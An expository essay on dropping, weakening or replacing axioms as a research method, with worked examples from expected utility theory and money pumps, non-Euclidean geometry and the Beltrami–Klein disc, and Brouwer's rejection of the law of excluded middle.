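# Giving up axioms as a research strategy in theories of agency

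## What it means to give up an axiom

Formal theories of agency describe how idealised agents rank options, how strongly they believe things, and how they reason and choose. Economists, philosophers and logicians work on these theories, as do researchers in agent foundations, a small field that studies the mathematics of idealised agents, largely out of concern for AI alignment. Each theory starts from axioms, which are statements or rules it assumes without proof. A typical axiom is that an agent can compare any two options, or that it believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.

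Some of these axioms look doubtful as descriptions of people or machines, and a few look doubtful even as ideals. One way to make progress is to give up a single axiom, keep the others, and see what theory remains. In a famous precedent, nineteenth-century mathematicians gave up Euclid's parallel postulate and arrived at geometries no less consistent than Euclid's. Logicians, set theorists and decision theorists have since tried the same thing, with mixed results.

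### Models, consistency and independence

A very small theory is enough to introduce the logical vocabulary. Write x < y for "x ranks below y" and assume three axioms:

1. Nothing ranks below itself.
2. If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
3. Of any two different items, one ranks below the other.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in their usual order are a model of this theory. A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. The standard way to show consistency is to give a model, because anything that follows from the axioms is also true in the model, and no contradiction is true in any structure.

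Models also show whether an axiom is superfluous. Take three items a, b and c, where a < b and c is neither above nor below the other two. The first two axioms hold and the third fails, so the third does not follow from the first two. Logicians call it independent of them. The second axiom is also independent, as rock, paper, scissors shows. No move beats itself, and of any two different moves one beats the other, but the second axiom fails because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

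With three items, anyone can check all this by hand. For theories about infinitely many objects, the usual substitute is a proof of relative consistency, which shows that the new theory is consistent if some older theory is. David Hilbert made the technique systematic in his *Foundations of Geometry* of 1899. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Hilbert took "point" to mean a pair of real numbers, gave "line" and "lies on" matching algebraic meanings, and observed that the axioms of geometry then become theorems about real numbers. Any derivation of a contradiction from the axioms would therefore also yield a contradiction about real numbers. To prove an axiom independent of the others, one looks for an interpretation that makes the other axioms theorems and that axiom false. Schlimm (2013), in *Axioms in Mathematical Practice*, points out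 that after Kurt Gödel's results of 1931, relative proofs are in most cases the best anyone can hope for.

The logician Gottlob Frege had two objections to Hilbert's procedure. The first was that changing what "point" means changes the subject, so a fact about pairs of numbers has little bearing on the original thoughts about points. The second was that consistency does not guarantee existence. The statements "A is intelligent", "A is omnipresent" and "A is omnipotent" may well be consistent, but it does not follow that there is such a being. Mathematicians have mostly sided with Hilbert. Frege's objections still have some force in the theory of agency, though, because "preference" and "belief" have a subject matter that people care about. A model can show that preferences of a certain shape are logically possible, but this does not settle whether a rational agent could have them.

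### Deleting, weakening and replacing

Suppose somebody wants to be rid of the third axiom above, the one under which any two items are comparable.

Deleting an axiom means assuming nothing in its place. Every model of the old theory is still a model of what remains, and there are new models, such as the one containing a, b and c. Anything provable from the remaining axioms was already provable from the full set, so deletion can add neither a contradiction nor a new theorem. It is useful because it allows distinctions that the old axiom ruled out. An item is maximal if nothing ranks above it, and greatest if everything else ranks below it. Under the third axiom, the two words pick out the same item. Without that axiom, b and c are both maximal and nothing is greatest, so "choose the best" and "choose something that nothing beats" become different instructions.

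Weakening the axiom means replacing it with an assumption that follows from it. Two items are unranked if neither is below the other. One weaker assumption is that if x and y are unranked, and y and z are unranked, then x and z are unranked. The third axiom implies this, because under it an item is unranked only with itself. The weaker assumption allows ties, as when two runners finish in the same time, but it still rules out cases where a ranks below b and c is unranked with both. The resulting theory has more models than the original and more theorems than if the axiom had been deleted. Economists' ordinary notion of preference, which allows indifference, has this structure.

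Replacing the axiom means assuming something incompatible with it, for instance that some two different items are unranked. No model of the old theory is then a model of the new one. The new theory has theorems that contradict the old one, and its consistency has to be shown, which the example of a, b and c does here. The old theory has to be recovered inside the new one, for instance by considering only a and b, where the third axiom still holds. Classical non-Euclidean geometry replaced an axiom in this way, and much of the work went into questions of this sort.

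### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The axioms most often disputed in the theory of agency go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their system in 1944. It concerns lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, and A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them, that is, A ≼ B and B ≼ A. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms, which are given below with one small correction.

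- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: comparisons chain together. If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was. For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≼ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≼ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity: a suitable gamble on a worse and a better lottery matches anything in between. If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a p between 0 and 1, endpoints included, with pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

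(The name of the third axiom is unlucky. It has nothing to do with the logical independence of one axiom from others.)

A small change in the wording of an axiom can admit agents that nobody had in mind. The encyclopedia states the independence axiom in only one direction, leaving out the "only if". Together with the other three axioms, this version allows an agent who prefers a certain win to everything else and is indifferent between all other lotteries over winning and losing, including a certain loss. Such an agent values a 99% chance of winning no more than no chance at all. Adding the "only if" rules it out.

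Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

where the lottery L yields outcome o₁ with probability p₁, and so on. A theorem of this "exactly when" form is a representation theorem, and the theory that rational agents rank lotteries in this way is expected utility theory. The numbers are unique up to a choice of zero and unit, like degrees on a thermometer. (The proof also needs a technical assumption: the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall probabilities.)

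In the encyclopedia's example, an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, setting u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 gives u(Bangkok) = 3/4. The agent is then offered two tickets. Ticket X gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and ticket Y gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of X is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and that of Y is 0.4, so the agent prefers Y.

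The same conclusion follows from the axioms without using utilities. By independence, the agent can replace Bangkok in ticket X with the gamble it finds equally good, which turns X into a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and a 62.5% chance of Amsterdam. Ticket Y offers the same two prizes with a higher chance of Cardiff, so by independence the agent prefers Y to this gamble, and by transitivity it prefers Y to X. The ranking is also the same with utilities of 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1, since X then scores 2.5 and Y scores 2.6.

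Where the argument breaks depends on which axiom is dropped. Without completeness, the agent may be unable to rank Bangkok against some of the gambles. Without continuity, there may be no figure of 3/4 to find, and without independence, nothing justifies the swap inside ticket X.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to choices where the probabilities are not given. He derived a utility function and a probability distribution over states of the world from axioms on preference alone. The sure-thing principle is the counterpart of independence in his system. It requires that if two acts lead to the same result whenever an event E does not happen, the preference between them depends only on what they yield if E happens.

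### Money pumps

Giving up an axiom in geometry harms nobody, but defenders of the axioms in theories of agency argue that an agent who gives one up may make worse choices. Their usual argument is the money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates it with an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The academic holds A and pays the dean a $20 bribe to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

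A money pump against the violators of an axiom is a sequence of choices in which such an agent, otherwise rational, pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole sequence in advance. The last condition matters because foresight sometimes lets an agent avoid the loss. If the dean charged only for the final exchange, an academic who saw the scheme coming would reason backwards. The final exchange would be tempting, so taking the second would mean ending up with A minus a bribe, which is worse than C. The academic would therefore accept the first exchange, stop there, and lose nothing.

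Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to let the academic keep A for a small payment, with no further dealings. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, and if the academic refuses that too, the dean offers C. An academic who refused all three would keep A for free. But the academic prefers C to A, and so would accept the last offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the payment, and the academic prefers A minus the payment if the payment is small. So an academic who foresees all of this pays at the first offer.

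This argument is stronger than the first, but it has premises of its own. Gustafsson assumes that what is rational at a given point depends only on the options still open there. A resolute agent, one who settles on the best plan at the start and sticks to it, rejects that premise and can refuse three times. Gustafsson argues that resoluteness runs into problems when spelled out. That may be right, but a money pump always defends an axiom about preference by using further axioms about choice over time, and a critic willing to give up the preference axiom may be willing to give up those too. The defence is also uneven across the four axioms, since Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only an argument that comes close to being one for continuity.

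### Changing axioms as a method

In *On the creative role of axiomatics*, Schlimm (2008) argues that axioms can lead to new mathematical notions, against Felix Klein's view that they help with proofs but come at the end of a development, too late to be of creative use. Drawing on the history of lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, Schlimm describes three ways this can happen: mathematicians can find axioms common to several known domains, axiomatise one domain and then discover others that fit, or modify an existing system by adding, deleting or changing axioms.

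The case of modification began with an oversight by Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote in 1880 that the distributive law of the algebra of classes, a(b + c) = ab + ac, was easy to prove from the other laws but that the proof was too tedious to give. Ernst Schröder looked for the proof. He split the equation into two halves, proved one, and found a model in which the other half fails while the remaining laws hold. The model came from his earlier work on collections of formulas drawn from a stock of 990. The remaining laws define a lattice, and within a few years other mathematicians had pointed out further examples, some in geometry. Little more happened until the 1930s, when several people rediscovered the notion and Garrett Birkhoff made a branch of algebra out of it.

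Schröder could not get lattices by deleting an axiom from the 1877 system as it stood; he had to rearrange the system first. The result of deleting an axiom therefore depends on how the theory has been divided into axioms. Schröder's model mattered because it was already an object of study. In his later paper, Schlimm observes more generally that mathematicians usually want a modified system to have genuine models rather than ones invented for the purpose.

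Economists routinely prove that their axioms are independent by dropping each one in turn and giving a rule that satisfies the rest, but only some of these rules are of interest beyond the proof. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which is about how a planner should combine the preferences of many individuals, does this in its appendix. Without the anonymity axiom, the planner can use a weighted sum of individual utilities in which some people count for more than others, which is a view somebody might hold. When another axiom is dropped, the example is a planner who is indifferent between everything, which serves only to prove independence.

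Schlimm's history covers successes, so it doesn't show how many modified systems led nowhere. But it does refute Klein's claim as a general one. Cantú (2023), in *What is Axiomatics?*, likewise counts the search for new ideas among the purposes of axioms.

In decision theory, the fullest discussion comes from economists. A representation theorem shows that a formula and a set of axioms are equivalent, so a theory fits the data equally well in either form. In *What are axiomatizations good for?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) ask why an economist who only wants predictions should then care about the axioms. They answer that axioms are a legitimate means of persuasion. Axioms help people judge a theory that is too new to test, that nobody can test, or that has already failed along with its rivals. The last case is the usual one, and the psychologist Amos Tversky used to say that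 he could design an experiment to refute any axiom. When data refute a theory, its axioms help researchers identify which part to replace first.

Gilboa and colleagues also explain why some weakenings convince nobody. Suppose the independence axiom is restricted to lotteries whose prizes, in whole dollars, are all prime numbers. This is a logically valid weakening, since any agent that satisfies the original axiom satisfies the restricted one. But readers will ask why anyone would trust the axiom only for prime prizes, and will suspect the author of hiding failures. Restricting the axiom to lotteries with no probabilities between 0 and 0.1 is also a weakening, but there is a reason for it, since experiments show that people have trouble with small probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues readily admit that part of this is sociology. Still, their underlying point seems right that there are far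 more logically possible ways to give up an axiom than are worth studying, and that choosing among them requires a diagnosis of what was wrong with the original.

Savage's sure-thing principle is probably the closest thing in decision theory to the parallel postulate, the axiom that critics of the system attack first. An axiom can be harmless in a limited setting and fail outside it. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to 180 degrees as nearly as anyone can measure, while those of a triangle drawn across a continent add up to noticeably more. Savage likewise meant his theory for what he called small worlds, in which an agent can think through beforehand everything it might learn.

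The comparison with non-Euclidean geometry is looser when applied to agent foundations as a whole. It rests on the field's models that contain agents that know their own source code and predictors that never err. These are strange additions to the world rather than the result of removing a single axiom, and other work in the field tries to do without them.

### Five questions

To judge whether giving up an axiom has paid off, it helps to ask the same things each time.

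1. Is there a model of the new theory, or a proof of relative consistency? After deletion or weakening, any model of the old theory will serve. After replacement somebody has to build one, and Frege's worry then applies: the model may have little to do with the things the theory was supposed to be about.

2. Can one recover the old theory, as a special case of the new one or by translation into it? If so, nobody has to throw away earlier results. Recovery can also be approximate. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) deals with axioms that hold only within some tolerance, and connects small departures from an axiom with the existence of a utility function close to one that the old theory allows.

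3. Are there new theorems or tools? A replaced axiom can lead to theorems that the old theory contradicts. A deleted one cannot, and there the gain has to come from new distinctions, from models nobody had considered, or from a new representation theorem for the larger class of agents.

4. Does anyone use the theory for something outside it? Mathematicians can be content with a beautiful structure. A theory of agency ought sooner or later to help somebody describe, advise or build an agent.

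5. What is the price? Familiar theorems may fail, proofs may get longer, and where there was one utility function or one probability distribution there may now be many. An agent may also become open to a money pump, or escape it only by giving up a second axiom.

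## The parallel postulate and non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid began the *Elements*, around 300 BC, with five postulates. In modern wording, the first four are that exactly one straight line passes through any two points, that one can extend a straight segment indefinitely, that there is a circle with any given centre and radius, and that all right angles are equal. The fifth is that if a straight line crosses two others and the interior angles on one side of it add up to less than two right angles, then the two lines meet on that side if extended far enough.

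Most textbooks prefer the version of the fifth postulate that the Scottish mathematician John Playfair put into his 1795 edition of Euclid, which says that through a point outside a line there is exactly one line, in the same plane, that never meets the first. Proclus had already stated it in the fifth century, according to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019). Euclid's other postulates are enough to prove that there is at least one such parallel, and the fifth adds that there is no second one. To construct a parallel, we draw a perpendicular from the point to the line, then a second line through the point at right angles to that perpendicular. The figure is symmetric, so if the two lines met on one side they would also meet on the other. Two different straight lines cannot share two points, so these lines never meet.

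### Attempts at a proof

The parallel postulate attracted suspicion early, as the independence axiom did in decision theory. Euclid proved 28 propositions before using it, and he proved its converse. Proclus thought the postulate should be provable too. He also pointed out that some curves approach a line forever without reaching it, and asked how anyone knew that straight lines never do the same.

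For centuries mathematicians tried to derive the postulate from the other four. They typically assumed something that looked harmless but was equivalent to the postulate. John Wallis, in the seventeenth century, assumed that one can enlarge a triangle without changing its shape. Others assumed that the points at a fixed distance from a straight line form a straight line, or that rectangles exist. In a 1763 dissertation at Göttingen, Georg Klügel examined 28 attempts, found a mistake in every one, and suggested that no proof was possible.

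The Jesuit Girolamo Saccheri had tried another way in 1733, which was to assume that the postulate is false and look for a contradiction. He took a base AB, erected perpendiculars AD and BC of equal length, and joined D to C. One can prove without the fifth postulate that the angles at C and D are equal, but not that they are right angles. So there are three hypotheses: the two angles are right, obtuse or acute. The first is equivalent to the postulate, as Rose (2023), in *Notes on Bolyai's Appendix Demonstrating the Absolute Science of Space*, explains, and under the three hypotheses the angles of a triangle add up to exactly 180°, to more, and to less. (Omar Khayyam had studied the same figure more than six centuries before.)

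Saccheri refuted the obtuse hypothesis correctly. He then derived a series of theorems from the acute hypothesis, including that some lines approach each other forever without meeting, and rejected the hypothesis as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* objects that his idea of this nature came from Euclid's geometry, so he had assumed what he wanted to prove.

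Johann Heinrich Lambert, who also proved that π is irrational, took up the three hypotheses in 1766 and got further with the acute one. Call the amount by which the angles of a triangle fall short of 180° its defect. Lambert found that the area of a triangle grows in proportion to its defect. It is easy to see why the two are related. Cut a triangle in two with a line from one corner to the opposite side. The angles of the two pieces consist of the angles of the whole triangle plus the two angles at the foot of the cut, which add up to 180°. The defects of the pieces therefore add up to the defect of the whole, just as their areas add up to its area. With the angles in radians, the formula is

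area = R²(π − α − β − γ)

where R is a fixed length that the axioms leave open.

On a sphere of radius R, the area of a triangle is R²(α + β + γ − π). Replacing R with R√−1 gives the formula above, and Lambert remarked that one should almost conclude that the acute hypothesis holds on an imaginary sphere. He noticed similar correspondences between other theorems. For example, the medians of an equilateral triangle in Euclid's geometry cross at one third of its height. Papadopoulos and Théret (2015), in *Hyperbolic geometry in the work of J. H. Lambert*, report that Lambert placed the crossing above this point under the obtuse hypothesis and below it under the acute one.

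A triangle with angles of 40°, 50° and 60° has an angle sum of 150°, so its defect is 30°, or π/6, and its area is πR²/6, about 0.52R². The angles also determine the sides, which are about 1.08R, 1.22R and 1.33R. A flat triangle with these sides would have an area of about 0.62R². No larger or smaller triangle has the same three angles, and no triangle has an area above πR². The departure from Euclid is hard to notice in small figures. If R were a kilometre, an equilateral triangle with one-metre sides would have a defect of less than a tenth of a second of arc. As R grows without limit, the formulas approach Euclid's.

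Lambert admitted that he almost wished this geometry were true, because it would supply a natural unit of length: a triangle's angles would determine its size. But he also saw that it would rule out scale drawings and make trigonometric tables endless, since the ratios in a right-angled triangle would depend on its size. His memoir, published only after his death, closes with several sketches of a refutation. Papadopoulos and Théret (2026), in *Johann Heinrich Lambert's memoir Theorie der Parallellinien*, note that he conceded the failure of most of them, and that it is unclear whether he believed the last.

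### A theory made of the same theorems

Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan, published a geometry without the fifth postulate in 1829. János Bolyai, an engineer in the Austrian army, published his in 1832 without knowing of Lobachevsky's. Both assumed that through a point outside a line there is more than one line that never meets it. Saccheri and Lambert had already proved many of the same theorems, but Lobachevsky and Bolyai were no longer proving them in the hope of finding a contradiction.

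Bolyai, like his predecessors, began by trying to prove the postulate. His treatise separates two systems, Σ with Euclid's postulate and S with its negation, and any theorem that carries neither label holds in both. In the terms of the introduction, he first deleted the axiom, which left what he called absolute geometry, and then studied the result of replacing it. He also treated odd results more calmly than Saccheri did. He shows that in S the strip between two parallel lines is congruent to a strip that contains it many times over, and comments that this is strange but does not prove S absurd.

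The new theory needed a new definition of "parallel". Take a line a and a point Q at distance p from it. Some lines through Q meet a and others do not. Bolyai and Lobachevsky kept the word "parallel" for the two lines on the border between these groups, one in each direction, which approach a indefinitely without reaching it. The angle μ between such a line and the perpendicular from Q to a is the angle of parallelism, and it depends on the distance:

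tan(μ/2) = e^(−p/R)

When Q is close to a, μ is almost a right angle, and Euclid's postulate is almost true. At a distance of about 0.88R, μ is 45°, so the two parallels through Q are perpendicular to each other, yet neither meets a.

In the three-dimensional version of the theory, both men also found a surface, now called the horosphere, which can be thought of as a sphere of infinite radius. Euclid's plane geometry holds exactly on this surface if certain curves are treated as straight lines, so the new geometry contains the old plane geometry. Bolyai used ordinary trigonometry on the horosphere to derive the trigonometry of his own plane.

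Neither had a satisfactory proof that the new geometry was consistent, though Lobachevsky came closer. His trigonometric formulas correspond to those for triangles on a sphere, and he argued that any contradiction in his geometry would have a counterpart in Euclid's. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article describes this as apparently the earliest purported proof of relative consistency. But matching formulas do not by themselves provide points and lines that satisfy the axioms, so a sceptic could still regard the new geometry as only algebra.

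Hardly anybody noticed Lobachevsky's and Bolyai's work. The St Petersburg Academy rejected Lobachevsky's paper, and Bolyai's 24 pages appeared as an appendix to his father's textbook. The father sent a copy to his old friend Carl Friedrich Gauss, the most eminent mathematician in Europe, who replied that praising the work would mean praising himself, because he had reached nearly all the same results. Gauss had published none of them, and he made no public statement about Bolyai's work.

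### The Beltrami–Klein disc

In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami described a model of the new plane inside Euclid's plane. Felix Klein reached the same model in 1871 through projective geometry, the study of the properties of figures that are unchanged by projection from one plane to another. The model starts with an ordinary circle of radius 1.

The points of the model are the points strictly inside the circle. Its lines are the chords, without their endpoints. Distance needs a new definition, since chords are short and the lines of the theory have to be endless. Given two points P and Q, extend the chord through them until it reaches the circle, at A beyond P and at B beyond Q. With AQ, PB, AP and QB as ordinary lengths, the distance between P and Q is

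d(P, Q) = (R/2) · ln[(AQ · PB) / (AP · QB)]

As Q moves towards B, the length QB shrinks to zero and the distance grows without limit. Someone who walks from the centre in steps of length R has covered 76% of the radius after one step, 96% after two and 99.5% after three, and never reaches the edge.

Two figures are congruent if some transformation carries one onto the other while mapping the disc onto itself and chords onto chords. Such transformations leave d unchanged. As in Euclid, a right angle is an angle equal to its adjacent angle. Right angles in the model often look skewed. However, angles at the centre of the disc have their ordinary size, and a chord that looks perpendicular to a diameter is perpendicular to it.

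The first four postulates are now theorems about the inside of a circle. Any two points lie on exactly one chord. One can extend any segment by any length, because the edge is infinitely far away. Every point is the centre of a circle of every radius, although the circle looks like an ellipse unless that point is the centre of the disc. All right angles are equal, because the permitted transformations can carry any point and direction to any other. The axioms that modern lists add, such as those about order and continuity, also hold.

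The fifth postulate fails in the disc model. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and centre (0, 0), and ℓ is the chord at height y = 1/2. A diameter that rises at more than 30° crosses ℓ inside the circle. The diameter at exactly 30° reaches ℓ only at its endpoint, which does not belong to the model, and flatter ones miss ℓ. So infinitely many lines pass through the centre without meeting ℓ. The postulate also fails as Euclid worded it. The vertical diameter makes a right angle with ℓ and an angle of 70° with the diameter that rises at 20°. The interior angles on that side add up to 160°, which is less than 180°, yet ℓ and the 20° diameter do not meet there. The model also agrees with the formula for the angle of parallelism. The centre lies about 0.55R from ℓ, and for that distance the formula gives 60°, which is the angle between the vertical diameter and the one at 30°.

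When the lines of Bolyai and Lobachevsky's geometry are interpreted as chords of a Euclidean circle, its axioms become Euclidean theorems, so the geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. This also shows that the fifth postulate is independent of the others, so the search for a proof could never have succeeded.

The mathematicians of 1832 had the mathematics for this construction, but they were not used to defining distance so freely. The natural approach was to look for a curved surface in ordinary space on which the new geometry holds, and in the early 1840s Gauss made notes connecting it with surfaces of constant negative curvature. But David Hilbert proved in 1901 that such a surface can represent only part of the new plane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* credits Bernhard Riemann with first seeing that one can take a region of the plane and assign it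 a rule for measuring distance, whether or not any surface in space fits the rule. Riemann presented this idea in an 1854 lecture, which was published only after his death in 1866.

Models only partly explain why mathematicians changed their minds. Rose attributes the revival of interest to the publication of Gauss's letters, which led readers to look for the original works. Mathematicians learned from the letters that a great authority believed in the new geometry, and the disc gave them a reason to believe in it themselves. Some philosophers still complained, much as Frege later would, that "straight" had changed its meaning. The complaint has some merit, but chords share more than a name with straight lines, because a chord is the shortest path between any two of its points under the distance d.

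### The obtuse angle and a second axiom

Playfair's "exactly one" fails if there is more than one parallel or if there are none. Having more than one is consistent with the other four postulates, as the disc shows, but having none contradicts them, because they imply that there is at least one.

In Lambert's refutation of the obtuse hypothesis, two lines perpendicular to the same base draw together until they meet, on both sides of the base. Meridians on a globe do the same, leaving the equator at right angles and meeting at both poles. On a sphere, great circles take the place of straight lines. A great circle has no end, but its length is finite, 2πR for a sphere of radius R. Straume (2014), in *A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870*, accordingly holds that the obtuse hypothesis conflicts with the second postulate, on extending lines. Riemann distinguished unbounded lines from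 infinite ones, and the obtuse hypothesis becomes tenable once lines need only be unbounded.

On an ordinary sphere the first postulate also fails, since infinitely many meridians join the two poles. Klein's elliptic geometry fixes this by treating each pair of opposite points as a single point, so any two lines meet exactly once.

Euclid's fifth postulate holds on the sphere, but Playfair's version fails. Euclid's version holds because two great circles meet at opposite points, so they meet on both sides of any third great circle that does not pass through those points. The two versions are equivalent as long as the other four postulates hold, so anyone who gives up the parallel postulate and also alters one of the others has to specify which version they mean.

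### Variable curvature and physics

Lobachevsky hoped that his geometry might describe physical space. He used astronomical measurements to estimate the angle sums of triangles formed by stars, but the results were too imprecise to settle the question. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, rests on a different and much broader theory than Lobachevsky's, although a popular account says Einstein discovered that the universe obeys the geometry mathematicians had developed by giving up an axiom out of curiosity.

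Gauss had shown that one can measure the curvature of a surface at each point without leaving the surface, and Riemann extended the idea to spaces of any number of dimensions. Euclid's geometry has curvature zero everywhere, that of Bolyai and Lobachevsky has −1/R² everywhere, and a sphere has 1/R² everywhere. In these spaces a figure can move about freely without changing size or shape. Riemann also allowed the curvature to vary from point to point, in which case a figure may have nowhere to move without distortion. Few mathematicians pursued this at first, and Klein's own scheme, which classifies geometries by their permitted movements, did not cover it. Einstein needed precisely this case, because in his theory curvature depends on matter and energy and so differs from place to place. (He also needed to treat time differently from the directions of space, which takes a further modification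 of Riemann's rule for distance.)

Riemann arrived at his geometry by generalising Gauss's work on surfaces, not by dropping an axiom, so general relativity is at best indirect evidence for the strategy of giving up axioms. The geometry of Bolyai and Lobachevsky has had more modest uses. In the early 1880s Henri Poincaré used it to study Riemann surfaces, which belong to the theory of complex functions. Rose mentions that it also applies in special relativity. The possible velocities of bodies moving in a plane fill a disc whose radius is the speed of light c. If d is Klein's distance between two of these velocities, with R = 1, the relative speed of the two bodies is c · tanh d.

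## The law of excluded middle and intuitionistic logic

The law of excluded middle says that for every statement A, either A or not A is true. It seems harder to give up than the parallel postulate, because it is part of the logic people use to argue about axioms. Saccheri relied on something similar when he assumed that the upper angles of his figure are right, obtuse or acute. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the law in 1908. Logicians call logic without the law intuitionistic logic, after intuitionism, Brouwer's philosophy of mathematics.

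### Brouwer's objection

For Brouwer, mathematics consists of mental constructions. A statement is true if somebody has a method for carrying out the construction it describes, and false if that construction can be shown to be impossible. The law of excluded middle then means that one can always find either the construction or a proof that it is impossible, and so that every mathematical problem has a solution. Hilbert had expressed that conviction in 1900, but Brouwer saw no evidence for it.

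*L.E.J. Brouwer's 'Unreliability of the logical principles'* (van Atten and Sundholm, 2015) contains an English translation of the short Dutch paper in which Brouwer made the argument. He accepts the law for finite collections, where one can check every case, and remarks that a machine or a trained animal could do the checking. He thought that people had abstracted the law from finite collections and then applied it to infinite ones without justification. One of his examples is whether the decimal expansion of π contains infinitely many pairs of equal consecutive digits. However many digits somebody computes, the pairs may still stop later or go on.

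An unsolved problem serves as an example only until someone solves it. Brouwer also used Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. But in the 1920s Brouwer found a uniform way to build such examples, which allows a solved problem to be replaced with an unsolved one.

Brouwer proved that no instance of the law of excluded middle can be false. Suppose somebody had refuted "A or not A". Then A would be impossible, since A implies "A or not A". But the impossibility of A is "not A", which also implies "A or not A", and this contradicts the refutation. So "not not (A or not A)" holds for every A. Brouwer concluded that someone who misuses the law will never discover the mistake by running into a contradiction.

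### Proofs as constructions

Brouwer's student Arend Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov later spelled out what the logical words mean on this view:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, and it is clear which.
- A proof of "if A, then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.
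- A proof of "there is an x with property P" is a particular x and a proof that it has the property.
- A proof of "every x has property P" is a method that yields, for any given x, a proof that it has the property.

Without the law of excluded middle, we lose the standard classical proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. By this law, √2^√2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, take a = b = √2. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2, so that a^b = √2^2 = 2. Such numbers exist either way, but the proof does not establish which pair works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* reports the mathematician Hermann Weyl's complaint that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

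Here only the proof is lost, not the theorem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a replacement, a = √2 and b = log₂9, for which a^b = 3. To see that b is irrational, suppose it were p/q for positive whole numbers p and q. Then 2^p would equal 9^q, but the first number is even and the second is odd. This proof by contradiction is constructive because it proves a negative statement. Brouwer rejects assuming "not A", deriving a contradiction, and concluding A, because that only proves "not not A".

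### Heyting's axioms and Kripke's stages

Brouwer had little interest in formal logic. In 1927 the Dutch Mathematical Society offered a prize for a formal system that captured the regularities in his reasoning, and Heyting sent in the only entry, under the motto "Stones for bread". His method was to sift the axioms and theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, the classical system of Whitehead and Russell, and then look for independent axioms behind those he found acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008) lists the axioms for propositional logic that he published in 1930, where ∧ means "and", ∨ "or", → "if … then" and ¬ "not":

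1. A → (A ∧ A)
2. (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A)
3. (A → B) → ((A ∧ C) → (B ∧ C))
4. ((A → B) ∧ (B → C)) → (A → C)
5. B → (A → B)
6. (A ∧ (A → B)) → B
7. A → (A ∨ B)
8. (A ∨ B) → (B ∨ A)
9. ((A → C) ∧ (B → C)) → ((A ∨ B) → C)
10. ¬A → (A → B)
11. ((A → B) ∧ (A → ¬B)) → ¬A

New theorems come from modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and A → B. Adding either A ∨ ¬A or ¬¬A → A as a twelfth axiom gives classical logic.

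Kolmogorov had already published a system in 1925, which he obtained by dropping ¬¬A → A from a list of six classical axioms. His system is weaker than Heyting's, because axiom 10, which paraconsistent logicians also give up, cannot be derived from his list without ¬¬A → A. As with Schröder's lattices, the result of dropping an axiom depends on which axioms one starts with.

One can show that A ∨ ¬A does not follow from the eleven axioms by using Kripke models, which Saul Kripke described in 1965. A Kripke model consists of stages of knowledge, some later than others, and whatever holds at a stage also holds at all later ones. A ∧ B holds at a stage if both parts hold there, and A ∨ B holds if at least one part does. A → B holds at a stage if B holds whenever A does, at that stage and at every later one. ¬A holds at a stage if A holds neither there nor at any later stage.

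Two stages are enough to make the law fail. Let P be the statement that a certain equation has a solution, and suppose P holds on Tuesday, when somebody finds one, but not on Monday. ¬P does not hold on Monday either, because P holds later, so P ∨ ¬P does not hold on Monday. But ¬¬P holds on Monday, since ¬P holds on neither day, so ¬¬P → P fails as well.

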